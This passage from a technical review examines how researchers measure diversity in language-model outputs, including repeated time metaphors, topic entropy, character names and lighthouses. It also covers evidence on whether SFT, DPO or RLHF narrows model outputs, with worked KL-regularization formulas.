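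The two-group description was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more diverse, because one metaphor dominates and the others are rare. In the new set, many of the rare metaphors come from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river and 5% used the next most common metaphor.

Brainstormed lists also make the effective number of metaphors unstable. It was 7.1 for the original set but fell to 2.1 without the 50 answers from one model that had responded with such lists.

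Metaphors about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same 15 models for metaphors about 11 other subjects and had Claude Fable 5 label 100 answers per subject with one main idea each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but 23% of those about nature.

The choice of measure can reverse such a ranking. Time was the least varied of the 12 subjects by average similarity within each model, but among the most varied by effective rank, which Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated. Their effective rank uses the same formula as the Vendi score, but they first subtracted the average from the embeddings. This removes the river that the answers share, and the small differences that remain point in many directions. Subtracting the average is therefore unsuitable for testing whether answers share a central idea.

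### Similarity between answers with different ideas

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to different prompts, which usually fell between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that if they just stay on topic, so this baseline is very easy to exceed.

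Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder one, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs among the original study's answers in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers with a clustering program and compared answers from different clusters. For another method, covering 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and labeled each answer with one main idea. The typical similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

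| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude | 54% | 20% |

The share of all pairs that passed 0.8 was about 1.9 times the share of different-idea pairs in the second row and 3.1 times the share in the third. The first row comes from the test with min-p sampling. Ordinary sampling gave shares at least as high, so these ratios would be no smaller.

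The harder null has biases in both directions, so that excess doesn't measure homogenization. All the answers in the null come from models, so if models share a style that makes different ideas look alike, the null is too high and hides some homogenization. But the null also leaves out every pair of answers that shares an idea, which makes it too low, because people answering the same prompt would sometimes repeat each other. Their answers might well exceed this null even if nothing had homogenized them.

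Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This affects the Vendi score as well. If a model writes sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas, and every pair has a cosine of 0.7, which is normal for answers to one prompt, the Vendi score is only 3.9. If the cosine is 0.8, the score is 2.7. A Vendi score computed from raw cosines is therefore not a reliable count of ideas.

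The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models has no null to compare it with. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the number expected if the models were fully separate than if they were fully mixed, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers with a normal range of ideas.

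The re-examination confirms that models concentrate heavily on one metaphor for time, and that answers to the same prompt are more alike than answers with different ideas would be. Newer models show no sign of improvement on the original measure, with an average similarity of about 0.8 within each of the 15 models, close to that of the older ones.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the critique came out. In the new version, they call the river group primary and the weaver group secondary, and they acknowledge that this division may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. They do not cite the critique and do not seem to have replied to it separately.

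### Asking for more variety

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that developers need to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method can't represent every change possible without retraining, and that no one has shown that min-p increases variety. They tried changing the prompt instead, testing five new wordings on 12 subjects. One wording asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

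All five raised the measured diversity. The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank of a single model's 50 answers from 17 to 29 on average, and the effective rank of all 15 models' answers together from 44 to 120. It also produced the shortest answers, so extra length doesn't explain the gain.

The evidence that models produced more ideas is weaker. Among the answers that Claude Fable 5 could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompt wordings. But the share of all answers that it couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the new metaphors were good. A prompt can move models away from their most common answer, but some of the extra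 spread may come from odder wording.

### What a human sample would settle

People have compared time to a river since antiquity. A model that usually makes this comparison may have lost other metaphors, or it may be accurately reproducing a human habit. Determining which requires comparing its answers with people's answers to the same prompt.

If 60% of people chose the river, two people picked at random would both choose it 36% of the time, compared with 72% for two single-metaphor answers from the new set. The models would then be clearly more repetitive than people. If 85% of people chose it, their rate would also be about 72%, and the models would merely be conventional on this prompt. A human sample would also show how often people's answers pass 0.8, providing a realistic null to replace the harder one.

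The human sample has to match the models' task in wording, length and number of answers. Who should write the answers depends on the research question. If the worry is that fifty people will now all use one model, the right comparison is one answer from each of fifty people. Fifty answers from one person would test whether a model repeats itself more than an individual does, and most people would run out of new metaphors long before the fiftieth answer.

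Collecting such answers has become difficult because paid online workers may use a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with three prompts, suspected that models had written most of the answers, and did not use them. Supervised writing sessions would avoid this problem. For fiction, researchers could use stories that several people wrote for the same online prompt before ChatGPT existed.

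### Comparing tuned models with one another

Even a good human sample would not show what preference tuning did. Jiang and colleagues list instruction-tuned or chat models and leave base models to future work, and Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models are also finished assistants. The two studies therefore measure how similar the outputs of tuned models are, but not how much of that similarity existed before tuning. A base model trained on thousands of river metaphors might also use them often.

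The human ratings in Infinity-Chat are indirectly relevant to tuning. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. The scores agreed less with the human ratings on answers that people had rated about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, RLHF will push the language model toward that answer, reducing variety without improving quality.

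That mechanism is plausible, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence for it. Correlations nearly always fall when a researcher keeps only items with similar scores, because there is less variation to predict. Agreement also fell on answers that divided the raters, where an average of 25 ratings is less certain.

Karouzos et al. and Guo et al. compared tuned models directly with base models and found that stories became less varied in meaning after tuning. Experiments that fine-tune a model and then count its metaphors can test the cause more directly.

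Comparing a base model with its tuned version removes only part of the null problem. Both models answer the same prompts, but the tuned model may have a more uniform style that makes all its answers more similar, whatever their ideas. A researcher should therefore measure the similarity of answers with different ideas separately for each model. Suppose the average similarity across all pairs of answers is 0.65 for the base model and 0.80 for the tuned one, but pairs with different ideas already average 0.58 and 0.70. Those pairs show a gap of 0.12 without any repeated ideas, so most of the overall 0.15 gap could reflect a change of style rather than a loss of variety in meaning. To check whether the ideas also narrowed, people or a model could label the main idea of a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

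## Measuring the range of topics

A model's style and topics can vary independently, so researchers measure the range of topics separately. They give prompts that leave the topic open, label what each output is about and count the labels. A good labeller ignores wording and layout, so a shared style should distort this measure less than it distorts one based on embeddings.

### From outputs to counts

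Suppose a model writes 50 news stories on topics of its choice, and 25 (50%) are about politics, 15 (30%) about sport and 10 (20%) about the weather. Topic entropy is the Shannon index of these shares, which is 1.03 with natural logarithms. The effective number of topics is e raised to that power, or 2.8. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report entropy in bits, here 1.49, and the effective number is then 2 raised to that power, which is also 2.8.

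Many studies also report the share of outputs on the most common topic and the number of distinct topics. The number of distinct topics depends heavily on the number of outputs. If a model were equally likely to write about each of 100 topics, 50 stories would cover only about 40 of them on average. Even when two models write the same number of outputs, a small sample will understate the variety of the more varied model more.

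### How labels and prompts change the answer

Which model covers more topics can depend on how specific the topic labels are. Suppose a base model writes twelve stories, three each about one election, one football final, one flood and one bank merger, while its tuned version writes about twelve different town council projects. With broad labels, the base model covers four topics and the tuned model covers one. With specific labels, the base model still covers four, but the tuned model covers twelve.

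Programs that find topics automatically also differ in how many they find. In one dataset from *Experimental Evaluation of Dynamic Topic Modeling Algorithms* (2025), BERTopic found 224 topics in 1,609 texts and 385 after the collection grew to 2,714. Another program, HDP, found five each time. BERTopic's counts were high partly because of a setting that allowed very small topics.

Many researchers now use a language model to label topics. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to assign each text a broad category and a narrower one, such as mathematics and topology. When Claude 4.5 Opus relabelled a sample of about 33,000 texts, it gave the same broad category 75% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between related categories, such as medicine and biology. Each category's share of the texts changed slightly with the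 labeller, but the main differences between model families remained.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) sorted proposed solutions to climate change into topics, using both automatic clustering and manual correction. They first had GPT-5 mini extract key terms from each answer. A clustering program grouped 12,000 of the terms, the researchers corrected and named the groups by hand, and another program assigned the remaining 84,000 or so terms to the nearest group. This gave 48 topics, and a manual check found 89% of the assignments correct. Extracting relevant terms first keeps a base model's off-topic text from counting as variety.

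Prompt wording can matter as much as labelling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models open survey questions 200 times each. When Qwen 2.5 7B had to name an occupation, its effective number of answers was 2.1 with one fixed wording and 6.8 when the wording varied among ten paraphrases. Changing only spaces and punctuation made little difference. A study that uses only one prompt can therefore understate the range of answers a model gives to users, who phrase the same request in many ways.

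### What tuned models write about without a subject

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 openings that name no subject, including "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They gave these openings to sixteen models from four families without a chat template, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and collected 16,000 texts from each model. With a template, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

Without one, some outputs got stuck in a loop. Kwon and Zou called text degenerate if a string of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the output. By this definition, 6.8% of outputs were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. They cut each of these outputs where the loop began and labelled the text before it. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting marks, while Qwen often repeated polite closings such as "let me know".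 Llama sometimes repeated links to social media accounts, which in one case were real personal accounts.

Topics differed clearly between model families. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics 24.6%. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote about them the least, and its most common category was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others did, at 4.6%, and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions.

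Even so, Kwon and Zou found that the outputs covered a broad range of topics, with at least 50 texts in each of 123 categories. That count is partly due to the size of the collection, so the category shares better show how concentrated each model family is. Two GPT-OSS texts picked at random would share a category at least 13% of the time, and two Llama texts at most 9%. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more texts about medicine and biology, while conversational openings led to more about mathematics and programming.

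All sixteen models are tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning narrowed their topics. The model families' topic preferences could come from pretraining, tuning or both. These preferences are also a poor guide to ability, since GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law but does not seem to be worse at it.

### Choosing a single word

Parikh's census measures the choice of subject with one-word answers, which leave almost no room for style. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses from the 105 models. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. When the models were told just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

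Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Oak was just as dominant among trees when Parikh removed the instruction to use one word, so the instruction does not explain that agreement. Removing it did change the results for some categories of names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could write freely.

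Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

s = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of distinct answers. If 790 of 830 answers from other models are oak and there are ten distinct trees, another oak scores about 0.1 bits, while a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7 bits. Average scores ran from 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Phi-4, a small open model. The scores measure models as companies serve them, so they reflect more than training. Turning reasoning off, for example, raised the average from 1.54 to 2.10 bits across 25 models that allow it.

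Unlike the studies of metaphors about time, the census has a usable human comparison. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had earlier asked American students to list examples, and Parikh used each student's first answer. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. When listing trees, 31% of students named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named their own.

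The tasks were not identical, and students at American universities around 2004 are a narrow group. But a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain the models' favourites. If models had picked among the recorded answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answers would have averaged a 12% share instead of 63%.

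### Names and lighthouses

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) asked 20 models for stories in four languages, each built around five given pictures or words. It measured how often two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name, which is 1 minus the Simpson index, corrected for small samples. The average was 7.3%, as if each model chose evenly from about 14 names. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

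Telling a model not to use its 20 most common names cut the rate of matches to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches involved new names that the model repeated. Gemma, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The names also became stranger under the ban, and in the English stories the share found in the American birth records fell from 52% to 20%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so their results don't show whether tuning caused the repetition.

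In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of repeated elements in model-written stories. They collected 20,000 stories by giving each of four models five slightly different prompts, 1,000 times per prompt. They then used a language model to extract the characters' names, settings and occupations, and a statistical cutoff to separate the 11 most common words from the rest. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and "Elias" in 27%. The list also includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", so the 88.3% figure includes stories that aren't about lighthouses.

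They then checked how common these words were in sources that a model might have learned from. One of the four models was OLMo 3, whose training data anyone can search. They picked out the stories in that data with a classifier trained on passages that another model had marked as fiction or not. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
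|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The post-training data, used for SFT and the later stages, is the most likely source of the names. "Elias" is about 20 times as common in that data as in novels, and 46 times as common in the generated stories as in that data. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. If OLMo 3 simply reproduced the mixture of stories in its training data, most of the stories it generates would contain none of them.

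Frequency does matter in simpler conditions. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when its training stories covered fewer.

The 4% figure may also use the wrong denominator. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or adult material, which users had presumably requested. Stories written for open requests are more relevant to the prompt "Write a story", and lighthouses could be much more common among them. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among the more generic fiction. Counting the words only in answers to open requests would test this.

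The share of stories with one of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This rise doesn't establish that preference tuning causes the overuse, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO pairs. If the words are equally common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use them more. Hamilton and Mimno also did not generate stories from the OLMo 3 base model or the intermediate checkpoints, so their tracing shows where the words occur in the data but not when the model began to overuse them.

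Parikh tested how often checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B answered "serendipity". The base version never gave the word in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, even though it occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

### Comparing base models with their tuned versions

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) has the most direct test of topic choice. It used eight prompts of the form "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", covering subjects such as sports, philosophers and inventions, and sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 from a base model and its tuned version. The model was apparently Llama 3.1 70B, the paper's main test model. In all eight domains, the tuned version gave its most common topic more often and named fewer distinct topics. If tuning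 made no difference, all eight domains would differ in the same direction only about once in 128 tries.

The tuned model also seems to select a topic before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey started the model's answer with a few words about a particular topic, such as haggis. Its next-word predictions were then less certain when the prompt allowed any food than when it specified haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. This fits with the forced topic conflicting with one the tuned model had already selected.

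Parikh's checkpoints cover more categories. Each answered the 96 questions 20 times, and the table gives the average entropy of the answers in bits.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

For the largest model, the effective number of answers fell from about nine to about two. Some of that fall came from learning to answer the question at all, because the base models were continuing raw text. To exclude nonsense answers, Parikh also compared the probabilities that the models gave to about six popular answers per category. The narrowing was much milder on this measure, with SFT raising the most probable answer's share in the largest model from 44% to 58%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) also measured probabilities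 directly, for models choosing a number from 30 options, and found a less even spread after tuning in all 15 model pairs.

For fiction, Springer and colleagues compared eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name. Only some of the eight are topics in the ordinary sense. The average entropy of the labels was substantially lower for the tuned models. It rose with model size among the base models and fell with size among the tuned ones, so the gap was widest for the largest models. Because the labels came from an open vocabulary, near-synonyms could be counted as different, which probably inflates all the scores.

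In the comparison with the most model families, Peter and colleagues asked base and tuned models from eight families about climate solutions, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each. The base models' key terms were the most varied. After tuning, renewable energy came up more often, while alternative economic systems and social or political approaches came up less. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness also found less variety after tuning.

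The headline figure, that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, is misleading because it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 30% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 95%, about three times the original rate. The figure also compares large tuned models with small base models, so it includes any effect of model size. Tuned answers tended to be more concise, which could by itself reduce mentions of the rarer solutions but would not explain the rise in renewable energy.

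These results make it unlikely that the narrowing is only stylistic, since one-word answers have almost no style and a label for a story's location should not depend on its sentence structure. Writing can also be repetitive when its topics vary widely. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 tuned models write 1.1 million poems on 248 assigned subjects, and the word "light" appeared in more than 40% of each model's poems.

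The matched comparisons point in the same direction, but the evidence is limited. G. and Lindsey's test covers eight prompts and apparently one pair of models, and Parikh's complete sets of checkpoints come from a single institute. In every matched comparison, the prompt also fixes part of the subject, whether that is a food, a tree, a fairy-tale opening or a climate solution, so none shows how tuning changes what a model writes about when the subject is completely open. Kwon and Zou's 36 openings would work well for testing this, because a base model can continue them as easily as a tuned one, and the base versions of several of the Llama and Qwen models they used are public.

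## Finding the training stage and the cause

Tuned models usually cover fewer topics than their base models, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame preference tuning, others blame the example answers in SFT, and Fortier and colleagues think the convergence is already latent in the base model. The argument that preference tuning is the cause starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution.

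### What RLHF aims for

RLHF raises the reward of a model's answers but charges a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = average R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and R(y) is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers from the model in training, and is zero only when each answer has the same probability under both models. The KL coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

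The model that maximizes J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The formula has the form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence, which is the reading that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* proposes.

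Z cancels when comparing two answers:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and the river earns a reward 0.1 higher. If β is also 0.1, the exponential is exp(1), or about 2.7, and the tuned model should use the river 73% of the time. If the reward gap is 1 with the same β, the exponential is exp(10), and the odds in favor of the river are about 22,000 to 1.

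These gaps can reflect mild preferences. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers a to b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))). A gap of 0.1 then means that 52.5% of raters prefer the river, and a gap of 1 means that 73% do. If β were 1, the tuned model would choose between these two metaphors in the same proportions as the raters. At β = 0.1, it would choose the river 73% of the time if 52.5% of raters preferred it, and almost always if 73% did.

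Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the same formula applies to DPO, which targets the same objective.

### Does the objective favor collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective itself leads to mode collapse. If the objective's best possible solution is already narrow, better data or longer training won't make the model more varied. The paper describes a KL coefficient of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the best solution favors the higher-reward output by more than 10^43 to 1.

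They also consider equal rewards, which are normal in RLVR because every correct answer gets the same score. The exponential is then 1, so the two answers keep their starting ratio. An answer that was 15 times as likely as an equally good alternative stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. If SFT has already made some good answers rare, this training does not make them more likely relative to other good answers.

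*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that no answer with a positive starting probability falls to exactly zero. An answer can still become too rare to appear in practice. At odds of 22,000 to 1, someone who asked for 16 metaphors would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the thief metaphor.

The objective can also widen the range of answers. If the river starts at 90% and the thief at 10%, the thief's reward is 0.22 higher, and β is 0.1, the two end up equally likely. The outcome depends on which answers get higher rewards and how large the reward gaps are relative to β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) makes a weaker claim in its published abstract than in its title, stating that common settings "tend to" specify concentrated solutions.

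Training doesn't always end at the optimum, and it can miss in either direction. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favored from the start. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, so the formula can't explain any run that settled on 2, and it explains the others only if the model hardly ever said 2 at the start. Training itself probably added to the narrowing, perhaps because a number that came up more often by luck was also rewarded more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it.

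The losses were much smaller on real requests. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from ChatGPT users, with a separate reward model as the judge. With a standard method, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.88, a change smaller than its margin of error. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192, while variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514. The starting model had apparently already been tuned, so it may have had less variety to lose. Even so, these losses are far smaller than the collapse the formula allows, and the formula is better evidence that a pressure exists than of how strong it is.

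### Why familiar answers might earn higher rewards

When many answers are equally good, RLHF can narrow a model's choice among them only if their rewards differ for some reason other than quality. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that this reason is typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process.

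Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability for an answer as a stand-in for its familiarity, and write the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α ln π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so the bias raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. A model that named oak 60% of the time, willow 30% and pine 10% would now name oak about 89% of the time, willow 11% and pine 0.4%. The chance that two answers match rises from 46% to 80%. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect here, but the bias is part of the trained model and acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

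Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

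It is less certain that the estimate measures bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear or complete they are, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better answers.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, as it usually is, 0.57 becomes 0.0057 for a 100-token answer. With β at 0.1 and rewards on the same scale as the ratings, the power would be only 1.06, about the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.94. With β at 0.01, it would be 1.57. The ratings are good evidence that raters lean toward familiar text, but they don't show that the lean is strong enough to cause the narrowing seen in finished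 models.

### The early case against RLHF

People suspected RLHF early, partly because they were mistaken about which model had been trained with it. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was oddly certain of particular answers. Its author at first believed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF, and also considered whether the model had overfitted to a pattern in the instruction data, but found that this didn't explain everything. In a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the company Conjecture reported that the results did not recur in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They saw the effect more in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned with SFT. The two models may have differed in other ways, so this was only weak evidence against RLHF being the only cause.

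Kirk and colleagues then produced the best-known result against RLHF, using models whose training they could control. For summarization, they started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and ran SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and applied RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.05. At that value, if two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the formula gives the higher-reward output a probability of 88% and the other 12%.

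The comparison starts after SFT, so the large drop in the variety of summaries is the effect of RLHF on the SFT model. The comparison doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model, so it can't show which stage removed more.

The source of the SFT answers may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful drop in diversity for general instructions. For that task, they used existing models whose SFT answers came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. An SFT model that imitates those answers may already have low diversity, leaving little for RLHF to remove. The SFT summaries, by contrast, came from Reddit and were presumably written by many people.

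### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the whole training sequence because Olmo 3 includes several lineages trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They compared 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions about values, with 16 answers per prompt.

The Think lineage produces models that reason before answering. Its SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct lineage answers directly, and its SFT data came from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

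The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over all tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened in SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal in DPO. Both lineages use the same sequence of methods, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect where the loss happens. DPO removed 11% of the variety that Think still had after SFT and 37% of what Instruct still had. Differences in the DPO data could explain part of the gap, but a model whose answers are already alike also has less variety for preference tuning to remove.

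The most informative comparison is between the Think SFT checkpoint and the Instruct SFT checkpoint, which was trained from it. The Think SFT checkpoint had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and more SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%, so SFT can add variety as well as remove it. This comparison also avoids the usual difficulty of prompting a base model, because both checkpoints are tuned. It doesn't prove that the number of teachers made the difference, since the broader data also left out the reasoning and covered other kinds of task.

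The answers became less varied in meaning, though their wording stayed as varied or became more so. The average Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Because the scores are computed from raw embeddings, a more uniform style may account for some of that fall. Part of the loss of variety on maths and code also comes from the removal of wrong answers.

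The losses differed by task. Think lost 78% of its variety on a set of value-laden conversations and 79% on questions about common misconceptions. After SFT, it kept 36% on school maths problems but 54% on harder geometry problems, where it was right only half the time. Instruct's reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school maths problems, compared with its average of 5%.

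Written-out reasoning does not seem to cause the narrowing. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell, but the answers stayed about as similar to one another as before, except for stories, which became slightly more varied.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's answers much more alike. But it doesn't test preference tuning, because its rewards came mainly from checkable results. The RL-Zero models also changed less in other ways. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for Think and Instruct, and they solved 50% to 61% of the school maths problems, while Think solved 93%. They may have kept their variety partly because they learned little about most of the tasks during training.

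The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the argument about objectives. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which should allow the most extreme collapse, yet it removed little diversity on average. Presumably the rewards put hardly any pressure on stories or opinions, and training stopped long before reaching an optimum.

### Other model families

Two other sets of checkpoints run from a base model through SFT to DPO. The table gives each later checkpoint's score as a percentage of the base model's.

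| Study and model | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B | Variety of meaning, poems | 46% | 24% |
| Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, Zephyr | Uncertainty about the next token | 90% | 66% |

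Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a bias in preference data, but in their own test the diversity score for poems fell from 45.4 to 20.8 during SFT and then to 10.8 during DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred during SFT, which their theory doesn't cover. The DPO drop is still large, since it removed about half of the remaining diversity.

Liu found the opposite order in Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. Liu also asked each checkpoint the same factual questions ten times and counted how often all ten answers fell into one group. The share of questions where this happened rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse. But after DPO, 96% of the questions still drew answers from more than one group, and this count would miss a fall from six groups to two. Liu found almost no effect in Tülu 3 with the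 same test, so the result depends on the training recipe.

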